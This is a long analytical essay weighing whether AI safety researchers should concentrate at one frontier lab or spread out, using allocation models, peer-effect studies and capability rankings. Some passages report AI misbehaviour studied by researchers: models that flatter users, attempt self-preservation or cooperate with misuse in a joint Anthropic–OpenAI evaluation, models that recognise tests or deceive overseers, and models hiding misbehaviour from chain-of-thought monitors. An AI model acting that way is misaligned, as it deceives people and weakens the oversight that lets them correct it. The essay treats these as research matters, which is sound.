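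The revised review gives readers more help in comparing labs. It recommends AI Lab Watch, a site that scored companies' public conduct on safety, and reports that the site ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and DeepMind third, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. It also says a company is a much better choice if it acknowledges catastrophic risks and has teams to address them. Most people who follow such a ranking will end up at Anthropic. The ranking measures a company's overall conduct, so it can't show how much one more researcher would add there.

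But the ranking is less relevant to safety researchers, because 80,000 Hours thought a company's overall direction mattered most for people in general jobs and less for those whose work directly reduces risk. It guessed that protecting a powerful model from theft is useful however responsible its developer is. By the same reasoning, a researcher who builds safeguards could do a lot of good at a company with a poor score, as long as the company used those safeguards.

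80,000 Hours is connected to Anthropic through Karnofsky, who now works there. A footnote says that he co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder (Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving) and that his wife, Daniela Amodei, owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The 2023 footnote mentioned only the funding. These connections don't show that 80,000 Hours favoured Anthropic, and it still doesn't tell readers to join the company. If it did, the connections would make it harder to convince sceptics.

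### The case against joining any lab

Some people reject both Xu's advice and Ray's because they think safety researchers should not work at a frontier lab at all. Remmelt Ellen argued this about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. He thinks safety research at a lab can't keep up because engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, so the ways things can go wrong multiply faster than anyone can invent general methods to contain them.

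Ellen also argues that much of this research makes AI more useful and therefore easier to sell. Methods for inspecting and aligning a model help a company turn it into a product, and research into dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. A researcher who notices this has little power to stop it, because managers can reassign her and fire her if she refuses. Her visible presence also helps the company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers, which Ellen calls "safety-washing".

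His evidence was weakest on what happens inside the labs. He had heard that managers at Google were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time on Gemini, its commercial model, but the story had passed through at least two other people and he said he couldn't confirm it. His point about useful research has better support. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 80,000 Hours accepts that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Leike helped to develop, has arguably sped up the whole field as well as making models easier to control. It still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance, but notes that people disagree sharply about which research does.

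One commenter replied to Ellen that the labs may well build superintelligence whether or not safety-minded people take part. If a worried researcher turns down a job, the commenter argued, the lab will hire someone less skilled and less worried, and the safety-washing will continue "just marginally less effectively". The commenter added that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so a persuasive colleague who keeps warning about the danger can shift what everyone there thinks. The commenter even thought it was probably good for worried people to take jobs making models more capable, because colleagues can more easily dismiss a warning from someone whose job is safety than one from an engineer.

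This reply works well when one person refuses a job, but Ellen was also thinking about a whole community refusing. He compared this to a protest, which works better when many people turn up. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending jobs at the labs and said publicly that the labs had broken their side of the bargain, he thought many more people would see a need to restrict them. The person each lab would hire instead is then no longer the right comparison, because the refusals are meant to change public opinion and perhaps the law. It is hard to know whether this would happen. In a boycott, the labs would lose some good researchers immediately, while any new restrictions would come later, if at all.

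Ellen had already asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing certain jobs at the labs, and says it removed one of them. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the organization's 2023 review, replied that 80,000 Hours disagreed with Ellen about safety research. He said that working at a lab could be the best step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". The revised review still allows for that possibility, but it is noticeably more cautious about non-safety roles than Hilton's reply.

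In *Anthropic employees* (2025), Mikhail Samin argues that nobody should help make Anthropic's models more capable, because the company's part in the AI race makes a catastrophe more likely and brings it closer. He has no strong view about safety research there, writing, "Work on alignment at Anthropic if you must." He also claims, without giving a source for the number, that dozens of people who work on capabilities at Anthropic would refuse the same job at OpenAI or DeepMind.

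A commenter defended Anthropic with a rough calculation. The commenter claimed, without giving a source, that the world spends $0.1 billion a year on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable. A company that adds $0.1 billion to each would then double the spending on safety and raise the spending on capabilities by only 0.05 per cent. Another commenter rejected the calculation's assumption that money buys progress in safety. This commenter argued that more than 20 years of alignment research had produced nothing that everyone in the field would call a breakthrough, and that most alignment researchers had no plan to stop their discoveries from making AI more capable. The first replied that people had worked on capabilities for decades with little success before computers became fast enough, so slow progress in the past doesn't prove that alignment is hopeless.

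Someone who thinks safety research at a lab mostly gives the lab an excuse to keep building has no reason to prefer one large team to several small ones. But a researcher only partly persuaded by Ellen could still use his argument to choose between labs. She could ask which company is likely to publish her work, whether she could refuse to work on a product, and how much the company's executives would gain from pointing to her team in public.

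### Has anyone changed their mind?

Xu, Ray and the other people in the 2024 discussion have shown little public sign of changing their positions. 80,000 Hours did change its advice, but mostly before Xu's post and in response to events at OpenAI. More recently, Coxon publicly rejected both OpenAI and Anthropic after working at each, but he objected to what the companies were doing rather than to how many safety researchers each had.

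Public statements from the past year rarely address whether too many people are joining one lab. A researcher interviewed in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* advised anyone who thinks AGI is close to join a frontier lab, arguing that people have more leverage inside one than outside. He admitted he was biased. His argument is not a reason to prefer one lab to another.

80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a recent page for people who want to act on AI risk, tells employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It doesn't rank the companies. It gives three examples, all from OpenAI. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, and OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments. The other two are people who left the company: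 Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo, who founded a group that forecasts the future of AI.

*It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urged researchers to found a safer lab with a nonprofit board that could fire its chief executive. OpenAI had already tried that arrangement, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to start their own lab. The author was mocking the idea that a new company would escape the old one's problems, so the post isn't evidence that anyone wanted to spread out.

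DeepMind's safety team is still recruiting. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Google DeepMind, 2026) tells applicants that any team member can raise an objection and the others will listen. This describes how the team treats its own members, whereas Ray doubted whether the company's leaders would listen to the team. The team also says that some of its research ideas gain little from being pursued inside a frontier lab and can be done better elsewhere, which supports Xu's advice to consider jobs outside the labs.

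The team sees this outside work as an investment in the whole field. It reported that many of its alumni now work full-time on safety, some at DeepMind and many at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, so other labs benefit from people it helped train. The team asked people not to email its members individually because Google DeepMind already received too many such messages. Many people evidently consider working there, but the number of emails doesn't show whether the strongest researchers choose DeepMind when they could also join Anthropic.

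## When does the arithmetic favour one lab, and when several?

Xu and Ray disagreed partly about how much one more researcher adds to a safety team. Xu's case for Google DeepMind works best if each recruit adds less than the one before, whereas Ray's case for Anthropic rests on the assumption that the first recruits achieve little until enough others join them. A simple model shows how much the choice between one lab and several depends on which assumption is right. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

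Suppose one AI system will matter far more than any other, and three labs might build it, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. There are 150 safety-minded researchers to divide among them. If n of them work at the lab that builds the system, they make it safe with probability f(n). The best division is the one that makes this sum largest:

p₁f(n₁) + p₂f(n₂) + p₃f(n₃)

Here p₁ is the first lab's probability of building the system, n₁ is the number of researchers there, and so on. Researchers at the two labs that don't build the system contribute nothing, because the model assumes their work helps only their own employer. This assumption fits safeguards and influence over executives better than it fits published research.

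### If each recruit adds less than the last

One formula for diminishing returns is f(n) = 1 − e^(−n/50), where e is about 2.718. The first 50 researchers at a lab then have a 63 per cent chance of success, another 50 raise it to 86 per cent, and a third 50 raise it only to 95 per cent. With all 150 at the first lab, the sum is 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48, where 0.5 is the chance that this is the right lab.

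Sending each researcher in turn to the lab where she adds most gives a better result. The first 26 or so should all go to the most likely lab. After that, one more person there adds no more than the first person at the second lab, so new recruits should be split between the two. The third lab becomes worth joining once the first has about 46 people and the second about 20. With all 150 placed, the labs have about 74, 48 and 28 people, and the sum is 0.66. The exact proportions hardly matter, because 50 at each lab gives 0.63.

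Putting all 150 researchers at the favourite would be best only if that lab were at least 20 times as likely as each rival to build the system. With two equally matched rivals, the favourite would need a probability of about 0.91.

The gain from splitting also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the 50 in the formula becomes 200, 150 people at the right lab have only a 53 per cent chance of success. The best split is then about 126 people at the first lab, 24 at the second and none at the third, which yields 0.27, against 0.26 with everyone at the first. So if a lab can make good use of hundreds more safety researchers, spreading out gains almost nothing.

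The original formula also applies to a researcher choosing between a lab with 120 safety staff and a lab with three. If all those staff count towards n, she would raise the smaller lab's chance of success about ten times as much as the larger lab's. The larger lab's offer is therefore better only if that lab is more than ten times as likely to build the decisive system.

### If a team needs a critical mass

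Now suppose that researchers at a lab succeed with probability 0.8 if there are at least 100 of them, and achieve nothing otherwise. With 150 people, gathering everyone at the first lab yields 0.40 and an even split yields nothing. With 200, placing 100 at each of the two likeliest labs yields 0.64. With 300, an even split yields 0.80, while gathering everyone at the first lab still yields 0.40.

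| Returns to team size | Researchers | All at the first lab | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminish quickly | 150 | 0.48 | 0.66 (74, 48, 28) |
| Diminish slowly | 150 | 0.26 | 0.27 (126, 24, 0) |
| Threshold of 100 | 150 | 0.40 | 0 (50 each) |
| Threshold of 100 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.64 (100, 100, 0) |
| Threshold of 100 | 300 | 0.40 | 0.80 (100 each) |

Concentration is therefore better only when there are too few people to pass the threshold at several labs. Even then, not everyone needs to be at the same lab. Of the 150 at the first lab, the last 50 add nothing and could work anywhere else without loss. Someone who accepts Ray's argument for Anthropic needs to know roughly how many like-minded people are enough there, because beyond that number the same argument is a reason for the next recruit to go elsewhere.

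A threshold also makes it hard for researchers to reach the best arrangement when each chooses separately. A researcher who goes to the second lab achieves nothing unless 99 others join her. So each of 200 people might sensibly join the first lab, although they would do more good if half of them moved to the second lab together.

### Which lab to gather at

The case for concentration is strongest at the lab most likely to build the decisive system, which may not be the one safety researchers like best. Putting all 150 researchers at the second lab would yield only 0.29 under the first formula.

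Someone might still prefer the second lab on the grounds that its executives listen. If a large team would succeed 90 per cent of the time there but only 45 per cent of the time at the first lab, gathering at the second yields 0.27, compared with 0.23 at the first. Ray's comparison of Anthropic and DeepMind amounts to a claim of this kind.

She might also argue that safety-minded people help a careful company get ahead of a careless one. The model leaves this out by holding the probabilities fixed. But to match the 0.66 from the best split, gathering at the second lab would have to more than double its chance of building the system, from 0.3 to about 0.69.

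### If any lab could cause a catastrophe

If several labs build systems dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, it isn't enough for one of them to be careful. Suppose there are three labs, each with a 0.2 × e^(−n/50) risk of causing a catastrophe, where n is the number of safety researchers at that lab, and that these risks are independent. With no safety researchers anywhere, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51. Placing 150 researchers at one lab cuts its risk to 1 per cent but leaves the other two at 20 per cent, so the chance rises only to 0.63. Placing 50 at each lab cuts every lab's risk to about 7 per cent, and the chance rises to 0.80.

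This doesn't mean that every lab should get a share. If one lab ignored its safety staff, so that its risk stayed at 20 per cent whatever they did, it would be best to send 75 people to each of the others. The chance of safety would then be 0.73, compared with 0.69 if 50 people went to the lab that ignored them.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an extreme version of this problem, which he called "weakest-link". Each landowner on an island builds part of the sea wall, and the sea comes in at the lowest point, so the island is only as safe as its least careful owner makes it. In the opposite case, which he called "best-shot", several anti-missile batteries fire at an incoming missile and a single hit saves everyone, so only the best battery counts.

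Preventing misuse is close to a weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try every company's chatbot and use whichever has the weakest safeguards, so another expert at the best-protected lab does nothing to stop him. If the company had let her, a capable recruit to xAI's safety team of two or three in 2025 might have done more to prevent misuse than the fiftieth recruit at another lab.

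But the weakest link may be a company that few of these researchers would join. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests of ability. The record was then 162, and leading models have been gaining about 14 points a year, so Moonshot was four or five months behind. Even perfect safeguards at the main American labs would not stop people from misusing a model like that.

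Finding a safety method that every lab can use is closer to a best-shot problem. If one success is enough and attempts are independent, the chance that everyone fails is e^(−n₁/50) × e^(−n₂/50) × e^(−n₃/50). This equals e^(−150/50) however the 150 researchers are split among the labs, so the chance of success is 0.95.

Location matters again if colleagues make each other more productive, or if they copy each other's ideas and so fail together. For example, if 150 people at one lab made only as many independent attempts as 75 would, their chance of success would fall to 0.78. The lab must also publish the discovery, and the others must use it.

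A field can have both weakest-link and best-shot problems. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on why some countries are so much richer than others, combines the two in one model of an economy. When producers depend on one another's goods, a problem anywhere can greatly reduce output, but consumers can switch easily between finished products, so the most productive firms and industries have a disproportionate effect on output. Similarly, in AI safety, the best team might discover a method that could protect everyone, but the worst lab might fail to install it.

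### Chains and layers inside a lab

The commenter kave asked whether safety at a lab is an O-ring process or a Swiss-cheese process. The first term comes from Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), which models production as a set of tasks in which a mistake in any one can spoil the product. According to the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory*, the name refers to the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and the theory assumes that a firm can't replace one highly skilled worker with several less skilled ones.

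In the simplest model, the chance of a good product is found by multiplying together each worker's chance of doing a task properly. Ten workers who each succeed 99 per cent of the time make a good product about 90 per cent of the time. If each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the figure drops to about 35 per cent.

This makes strong workers most valuable beside other strong workers. For example, two products might each need two workers, and of the four workers available, two might succeed 90 per cent of the time and two 50 per cent. Pairing the two stronger workers together and the two weaker workers together yields 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.06 good products on average. Mixed pairs yield 0.90. Kremer showed that competition between employers would therefore bring highly skilled workers together.

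Keeping a dangerous model under control may be an O-ring process. Some staff limit what the model can reach, others watch what it does, and others respond to alarms. A bad mistake by any of them could undo the rest of the work. If so, excellent people should work together at one lab. Across the industry, though, the same reasoning can favour spreading out. When every lab has to avoid a catastrophe, each lab is like one task in the process, and the same improvement does the most good at the weakest lab.

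In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, kave wrote that someone who sees safety at a lab as an O-ring process might be less keen to work at any frontier lab. That makes sense for a researcher who can't control her colleagues' work, because her own excellent work can't make up for a serious mistake by one of them.

Some work is less fragile. Collins's *O-ring and foolproof sectors* describes economist Garett Jones's version of Kremer's model, which includes both O-ring work and "foolproof" work that can tolerate mistakes. Searching for jailbreaks is closer to the foolproof kind. A tester who misses one doesn't undo what the others have found, so even a modest team at a neglected lab can make progress.

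In the Swiss-cheese model, the psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents, compared an organisation's defences to slices of cheese with holes in different places. An accident happens only when the holes line up. AI companies often layer their defences against misuse in this way. They train their AI models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what the models produce and watch for suspicious accounts. If each layer misses 10 per cent of attempts, and the misses are independent, two layers let through 1 attempt in 100 and three let through 1 in 1,000.

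The first layer therefore stops 90 of every 100 attempts, while the third stops less than one more. This favours placing researchers at labs with few defences. The formula for diminishing returns gives the same pattern if each group of 50 researchers is treated as a layer that misses 37 per cent of failures.

Layers of defence are worth less when they share a flaw. Two monitors that read a model's chain of thought would both fail if the model had learned to keep signs of misbehaviour out of that text. A lab with several such monitors may gain more from a researcher who builds a different kind of defence than a lab with none would gain from a researcher who builds its first.

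### Can anyone tell which lab will lead?

If researchers could tell which lab would build the decisive system, they could go there and ignore the others. The best available record of which lab has led is Epoch AI's table of models that set new highs on its index, with data up to 1 September 2026. Eighteen models have held the top score since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Roughly half of the 17 handovers were from one OpenAI model to another, which doesn't matter to someone choosing an employer, but the lead passed between companies nine times.

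| Lead began | Company | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | 352 |
| February 2024 | Anthropic | 40 |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | 72 |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | 84 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | 200 |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind | 16 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | 216 |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind | 23 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | 180 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | 84 (to 1 September) |

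OpenAI led on about 80 per cent of those days, Anthropic on 16 per cent and Google DeepMind on 3 per cent, so the lead was more stable than nine changes in three and a half years might suggest. The future leader was still hard to predict from the current ranking. Always guessing that today's leader would also lead in exactly a year would have been right about 60 per cent of the time. Always guessing OpenAI would have been right about 74 per cent of the time, but that rule is much easier to choose in hindsight.

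If those shares of days were the real probabilities, the first formula would allocate about 115 of the 150 researchers to OpenAI, 35 to Anthropic and none to Google DeepMind. Neither Xu nor Ray recommended a split like that. The shares are a poor forecast because OpenAI built much of its lead when it had few serious competitors. GPT-4 alone accounts for more than a third of OpenAI's days.

Small differences in scores can also decide who counts as the leader. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, the long-time leader, by about a third of a point. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but the September table puts Claude Fable 5 ahead. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds results, and counts any increase as a new record, even one well within the margin of error. It also warns that developers can tune models to do well on particular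 tests, which makes some look more capable than they are.

Other rankings differ on which lab leads. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's new model topped Epoch AI's index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Anthropic's model led 167 to 164. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a competing index, ranked Anthropic's model above OpenAI's overall and placed Meta third among the labs.

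Google therefore had no model in that index's top three in early September. Its Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place by November, but Claude Fable 5.2 then overtook it, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also passed Google's model on 17 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, lists the Claude and GPT models as the top two on Epoch AI's index as well. So Xu's belief that Google DeepMind could plausibly build the smartest models still looks reasonable, as do the equivalent beliefs about OpenAI and Anthropic.

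The lab that leads an index may not be the one that builds the most dangerous system, which could be a model that a company uses internally and never releases. Still, the rankings don't support the 20-to-1 confidence that would justify putting all 150 researchers at one lab under the first formula. OpenAI led Epoch AI's index for only about five times as many days as Anthropic, and Google's rise in the autumn shows how quickly a lab can catch up.

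### Why not move later?

Researchers could gather at one lab now, benefit from working together, and move once it became clear which lab mattered most. Whether this works depends on how useful they would be as newcomers there.

Suppose the decisive lab becomes obvious in time, and everyone elsewhere moves to it. If newcomers are worth half as much as settled colleagues, starting together at the first lab yields 0.86 on the first formula and the best initial split yields 0.87, so it hardly matters where people start. If newcomers are worth only a tenth as much, the figures are 0.60 and 0.72.

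| A newcomer's worth, compared with a settled colleague | Start together at the first lab | Start with the best split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| One tenth | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One half | 0.86 | 0.87 |

How much a newcomer adds to a lab depends on the kind of work they do. Researchers who move to a similar job, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic, keep their skills and most of their ideas.

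Influence is much harder to take to a new employer. A newcomer has to learn who really makes the decisions, and executives have not yet seen whether her warnings prove right. They may also distrust someone who arrives with 100 colleagues just as the company takes the lead. Even Sutskever struggled to get computing power for his team at OpenAI, so a recruit of three months is unlikely to do better.

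Researchers who wait to see which lab leads may also get too little warning. Google DeepMind's two leads on Epoch AI's index lasted 16 and 23 days, less time than most people need to change jobs, and a company racing to finish a dangerous model may not want to hire 100 safety researchers. Researchers who mainly publish can gather at one lab and move if they guessed wrong, but those who hope to change a company's decisions probably have to join it well before anyone knows whether it will lead.

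## Do safety researchers do better work when they sit together?

A researcher who publishes her results can help every lab wherever she works, so in the best-shot model her employer matters only if her colleagues make her more productive. One commenter who replied to Xu thought strong researchers make each other more productive, but gave no evidence. Economists have looked for the same effect among scientists and inventors, with mixed results.

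### What colleagues can add

The most obvious benefit of sitting together is feedback. Someone testing whether a model deceives its overseers might spend a month on an experiment before realising that the model had recognised the test. A colleague who had made the same mistake could have warned her on the first day. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger 2009) gives the example of Werner Heisenberg and Niels Bohr, who spent days and nights discussing quantum mechanics in Copenhagen in 1926. Early the next year, while Bohr was on holiday, Heisenberg formulated the uncertainty principle.

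New researchers also need someone to tell them which problems are worth a year of their time, and a team of three may have nobody free to do it. A larger team can also let people specialise. One person can work only on the software that runs experiments, while in a small team she would also have to design the tests and check models before release.

Researchers at the same lab can save time by sharing tools. If a piece of testing software takes six months of one person's work, ten researchers at one lab can build it once and have 114 of their combined 120 months a year left for research. If they work in pairs at five labs and each pair builds its own version, they have 90 left. One lab loses this advantage if the first team to build the software publishes its code and the others can use it, but software written for one company's internal systems often won't run on another's.

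Researchers at the same lab can also study the same unreleased model. If two of them get different results, they can rule out the model as the reason, which researchers at different labs often can't do, and look for a flaw in one of the experiments.

### When more colleagues help less

A safety team may run out of compute before it runs out of good ideas. If a lab gives its safety staff 1,000 units of compute a year and a useful experiment takes 100, they can run ten experiments a year whether there are 20 of them or 40. The extra 20 people might choose better experiments, but running more would require more compute. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was short of compute, would probably have gained more from extra compute than from another five researchers.

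A team can settle on one approach too early. If its leader believes in using AI to supervise AI, a recruit will find it easier to get help and compute for that approach than for a different one. People who learned the subject from the same colleagues may also overlook the same flaw in a test. Separate teams waste effort by unknowingly repeating each other's failed experiments, but a second team that repeats a successful experiment may discover that the first team was wrong.

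### Scientists who lost their colleagues

Good scientists tend to choose good departments, so it is hard to measure how much colleagues help. The members of a productive department might have done well anywhere. Researchers have therefore studied events that took colleagues away for reasons unrelated to the work of the people who remained.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) measures how scientists' output changed after an eminent collaborator died unexpectedly. It covers 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died while still active, and 5,267 pairings of one of them with a collaborator at a medical school. It compares each collaborator with a similar scientist whose eminent co-author was still alive. After a death, the collaborators' output fell by 5 to 8 per cent, with papers in widely cited journals given more weight. The fall became clear only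 after three or four years, and their output did not recover.

The dead scientist's collaborators also published less with other people, so the missing joint papers can't explain the whole loss. Their losses were no larger if the scientist had good connections to the agency that awarded research grants. The loss seemed to depend on closeness in subject. Collaborators whose work overlapped most with the dead scientist's lost 12.2 per cent of their output. But those who had worked at the same institution lost no more than those who had worked elsewhere.

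This last result is less decisive than it looks. Azoulay and colleagues pointed out that an institution might compensate the people left behind, which would hide some of the harm. They also studied only established faculty, not students or junior researchers.

Waldinger could test the effect of nearby colleagues more directly. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities, and within two years it had removed 13.6 per cent of the physicists, 13.1 per cent of the chemists and 18.3 per cent of the mathematicians. Some departments lost several of their best people and others lost nobody, and universities took years to fill most of the empty posts. Waldinger used records from all 33 German universities between 1925 and 1938 to follow the scientists who stayed.

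Scientists in departments that lost colleagues kept publishing about as much as those in departments that did not. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) concluded that even very good scientists had no effect on the productivity of the people around them. The result is more convincing because the dismissals also caused disruption and probably extra teaching, either of which should have reduced output and made colleagues look more important than they were.

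In the 2009 version, however, Waldinger found that losing a co-author of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry. Many of these co-authors worked at other universities. Output fell only for scientists who had written with the dismissed colleague in the previous four years. Azoulay and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference between recent and older partnerships.

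Both studies suggest that researchers benefit from collaborators, and that it makes little difference whether those collaborators work nearby. Beginners may be an exception. In another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger reported that the quality of the local department was very important for PhD students, who did not yet have a network outside their university, but made no difference to professors.

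### Inventors in large clusters

For several years, a 2021 paper by the economist Enrico Moretti seemed to be strong evidence for gathering in one place. He studied American patents from 1971 to 2007 and found that inventors patented more when their city had more inventors in the same field. His main estimate was an elasticity of 0.0676, so doubling the number of inventors in such a cluster is associated with about 5 per cent more patents per inventor.

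Even at face value, the effect is small. If it applied to safety teams, 150 researchers at one lab would produce about 8 per cent more than three teams of 50. That extra work would be worth having if the researchers published everything and the other labs could use it. But the gain is far too small to outweigh the advantage of spreading out in the earlier examples with quickly diminishing returns, where an even split raised the chance of success from 0.48 to 0.63.

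The effect may not exist. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Wiebe, 2026) found mistakes in both tests that Moretti used to show that large clusters cause more patenting. The first test was meant to rule out that promising inventors simply move to large clusters. It followed inventors who changed cities, but ignored how much larger or smaller the new cluster was. When Wiebe took this into account, he found that moving to a larger cluster had no effect on patenting.

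In his second test, Moretti tried to isolate the part of a cluster's growth that came from changes in other cities. This was meant to exclude local causes, such as a subsidy that attracts inventors to a city and also helps them patent. But his code didn't sort the data by city, so it subtracted one city's figures from another's. With the code corrected, the estimate was no longer statistically significant. The American Economic Review, which had published Moretti's paper, published Wiebe's comment in July 2026.

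Clusters may still be useful despite Wiebe's findings. Inventors in large clusters patent more, and Wiebe noted that errors in the records of who moved where could have hidden a real effect. In his post *Moretti replication published in AER*, he also reported that the link between cluster size and patenting is much stronger in the largest clusters than Moretti had thought. A separate correction to how Moretti's code handled citations showed that patent quality, measured by how often others cite the patents, falls as clusters grow. Wiebe suggested that large firms in big cities may file many patents mainly for use in lawsuits.

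Moretti's clusters were cities, and each could contain many competing firms. A safety researcher in San Francisco is in the same cluster whether she works for Anthropic or for DeepMind's Bay Area team. So even if Moretti was right, his paper supports living near other safety researchers more than it supports sharing an employer with them.

### Why an AI company is different

German physicists in the 1930s wrote to colleagues at other universities all the time, and Waldinger thought this made their working lives fairly similar to those of scientists today. A researcher at an AI company, however, can discuss published papers with a friend at a rival lab but normally can't show him an unreleased model or tell him how her employer trained it. If her work depends on unreleased models or training details, her closest collaborators have to work at the same company.

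This makes the findings about co-authors more relevant to her than the findings about neighbours. A researcher who needs secret information has good reason to join the lab where others work on her problem, but one who works mainly with public models can keep her collaborators when she changes employer, as a physicist could when he moved from Berlin to Göttingen.

In the made-up example of the two job offers, the researcher achieved 40 per cent less at the smaller lab (6 units rather than 10). Losing one co-author of average quality reduced the German scientists' output by about 13 to 16.5 per cent, and losing a better one reduced it by more. So a 40 per cent gap would probably require the loss of several collaborators, or worse tools and less compute. Neither study shows how the losses add up when a researcher loses several collaborators at once.

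Experience should also affect the choice. Waldinger's result for PhD students suggests that someone new to safety research may gain a lot from a strong team. Azoulay and colleagues found that the death of an eminent collaborator did less harm to older scientists, and no detectable harm to those more than 25 years into their careers. A senior researcher with her own ideas and contacts would probably lose less by joining a small team, and she could train the people there.

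Compute is the hardest difference to allow for. Azoulay and colleagues warned that their results might not hold in fields that rely more on expensive equipment. Waldinger's results were similar for mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who rarely need a laboratory, but many safety experiments require a lot of computing power. A large team may get a bigger budget because of its size, or it may have more people competing for the same machines.

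All these studies also count papers or patents. A safety researcher may reduce risk more by finding a fault in a model the week before its release than by publishing a paper, but these counts would not include that work.

### What crosses company boundaries

Safety researchers at different companies have worked together. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) was written by researchers at several companies, including OpenAI and DeepMind, and people who later used its method needed only the published version.

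Anthropic and OpenAI tried a closer form of cooperation in early summer 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models (OpenAI, 2025). *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things, in simulated situations with some outside safeguards switched off. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse.

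The exercise addresses the worry about shared blind spots well, because each company ran its own tests on the other's models. It would have been less useful if all the testers had worked for the same company. But it covered only released models, so neither company could use it to catch a problem in the other's model before release. When the companies published their findings on 27 August, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5.

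In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some of its models' reasoning, a more recent example of useful knowledge leaving a company. Other labs could then check their own training for the same mistake, but they learned about it only because OpenAI chose to tell them, and after the affected models were in use.

Employees can't usually make that choice themselves. Confidentiality rules protect commercial secrets, and some also protect the public, since a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help people misuse it. But a company can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI, which suggests that researchers may hold back findings about risk even when no rule clearly forbids publication.

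People carry some knowledge with them when they change jobs, as many former members of DeepMind's safety team have done. They can't lawfully hand over trade secrets, but they can bring their judgement about which methods work.

A lab also needs people who can apply what others have published. Only someone with access to a training run can check whether it rewards reasoning that merely looks good. If every expert on the subject joined one lab, researchers at other labs could read all their papers and still miss the problem in their own training runs.

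### Compute and output per researcher

There are no public figures for compute per safety researcher at any frontier lab, so outsiders can't check the commenter's guess that Anthropic provides more than DeepMind. The closest was OpenAI's vague promise of 20 per cent of its compute for Superalignment, but outsiders couldn't convert that into an amount per person.

A recruit could not tell from an average how much she would get. A lab with 50 people and 1,000 units would average 20 units each, but five senior researchers might use 900 and leave the other 45 to share 100. She needs to know what the last few people hired at her level received, and whether their managers could get more for a promising experiment.

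Paper counts are no better at measuring output per researcher. One lab may publish nearly everything while another keeps its most useful results private, and a long paper by 30 people may matter less than a short one by two. Because both measures are doubtful, dividing the results of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* by Glass.ai's headcounts would produce a figure less reliable than either.

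Leike moved from OpenAI to an almost identical job at Anthropic, which allows a rough comparison of the two labs. If his new team produced much more than his old one, that might suggest Anthropic was a better place to work, but it couldn't show whether the cause was his colleagues, his models or his compute budget, because all three changed at once.

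## What can a few insiders achieve, and what takes many?

A researcher who joins a small safety team may give up good colleagues and some compute, but she may be one of very few people there trying to prevent a catastrophe. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks a few such people could do a lot of good. In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), he imagined ten seriously worried employees at a careless AI company.

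### Ten people at a careless company

The company in Shlegeris's scenario sometimes talks about the risks of advanced AI, but it doesn't worry much about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers never intended. The ten insiders have a small budget and few allies. The company keeps them on because firing them would be more trouble than leaving them alone.

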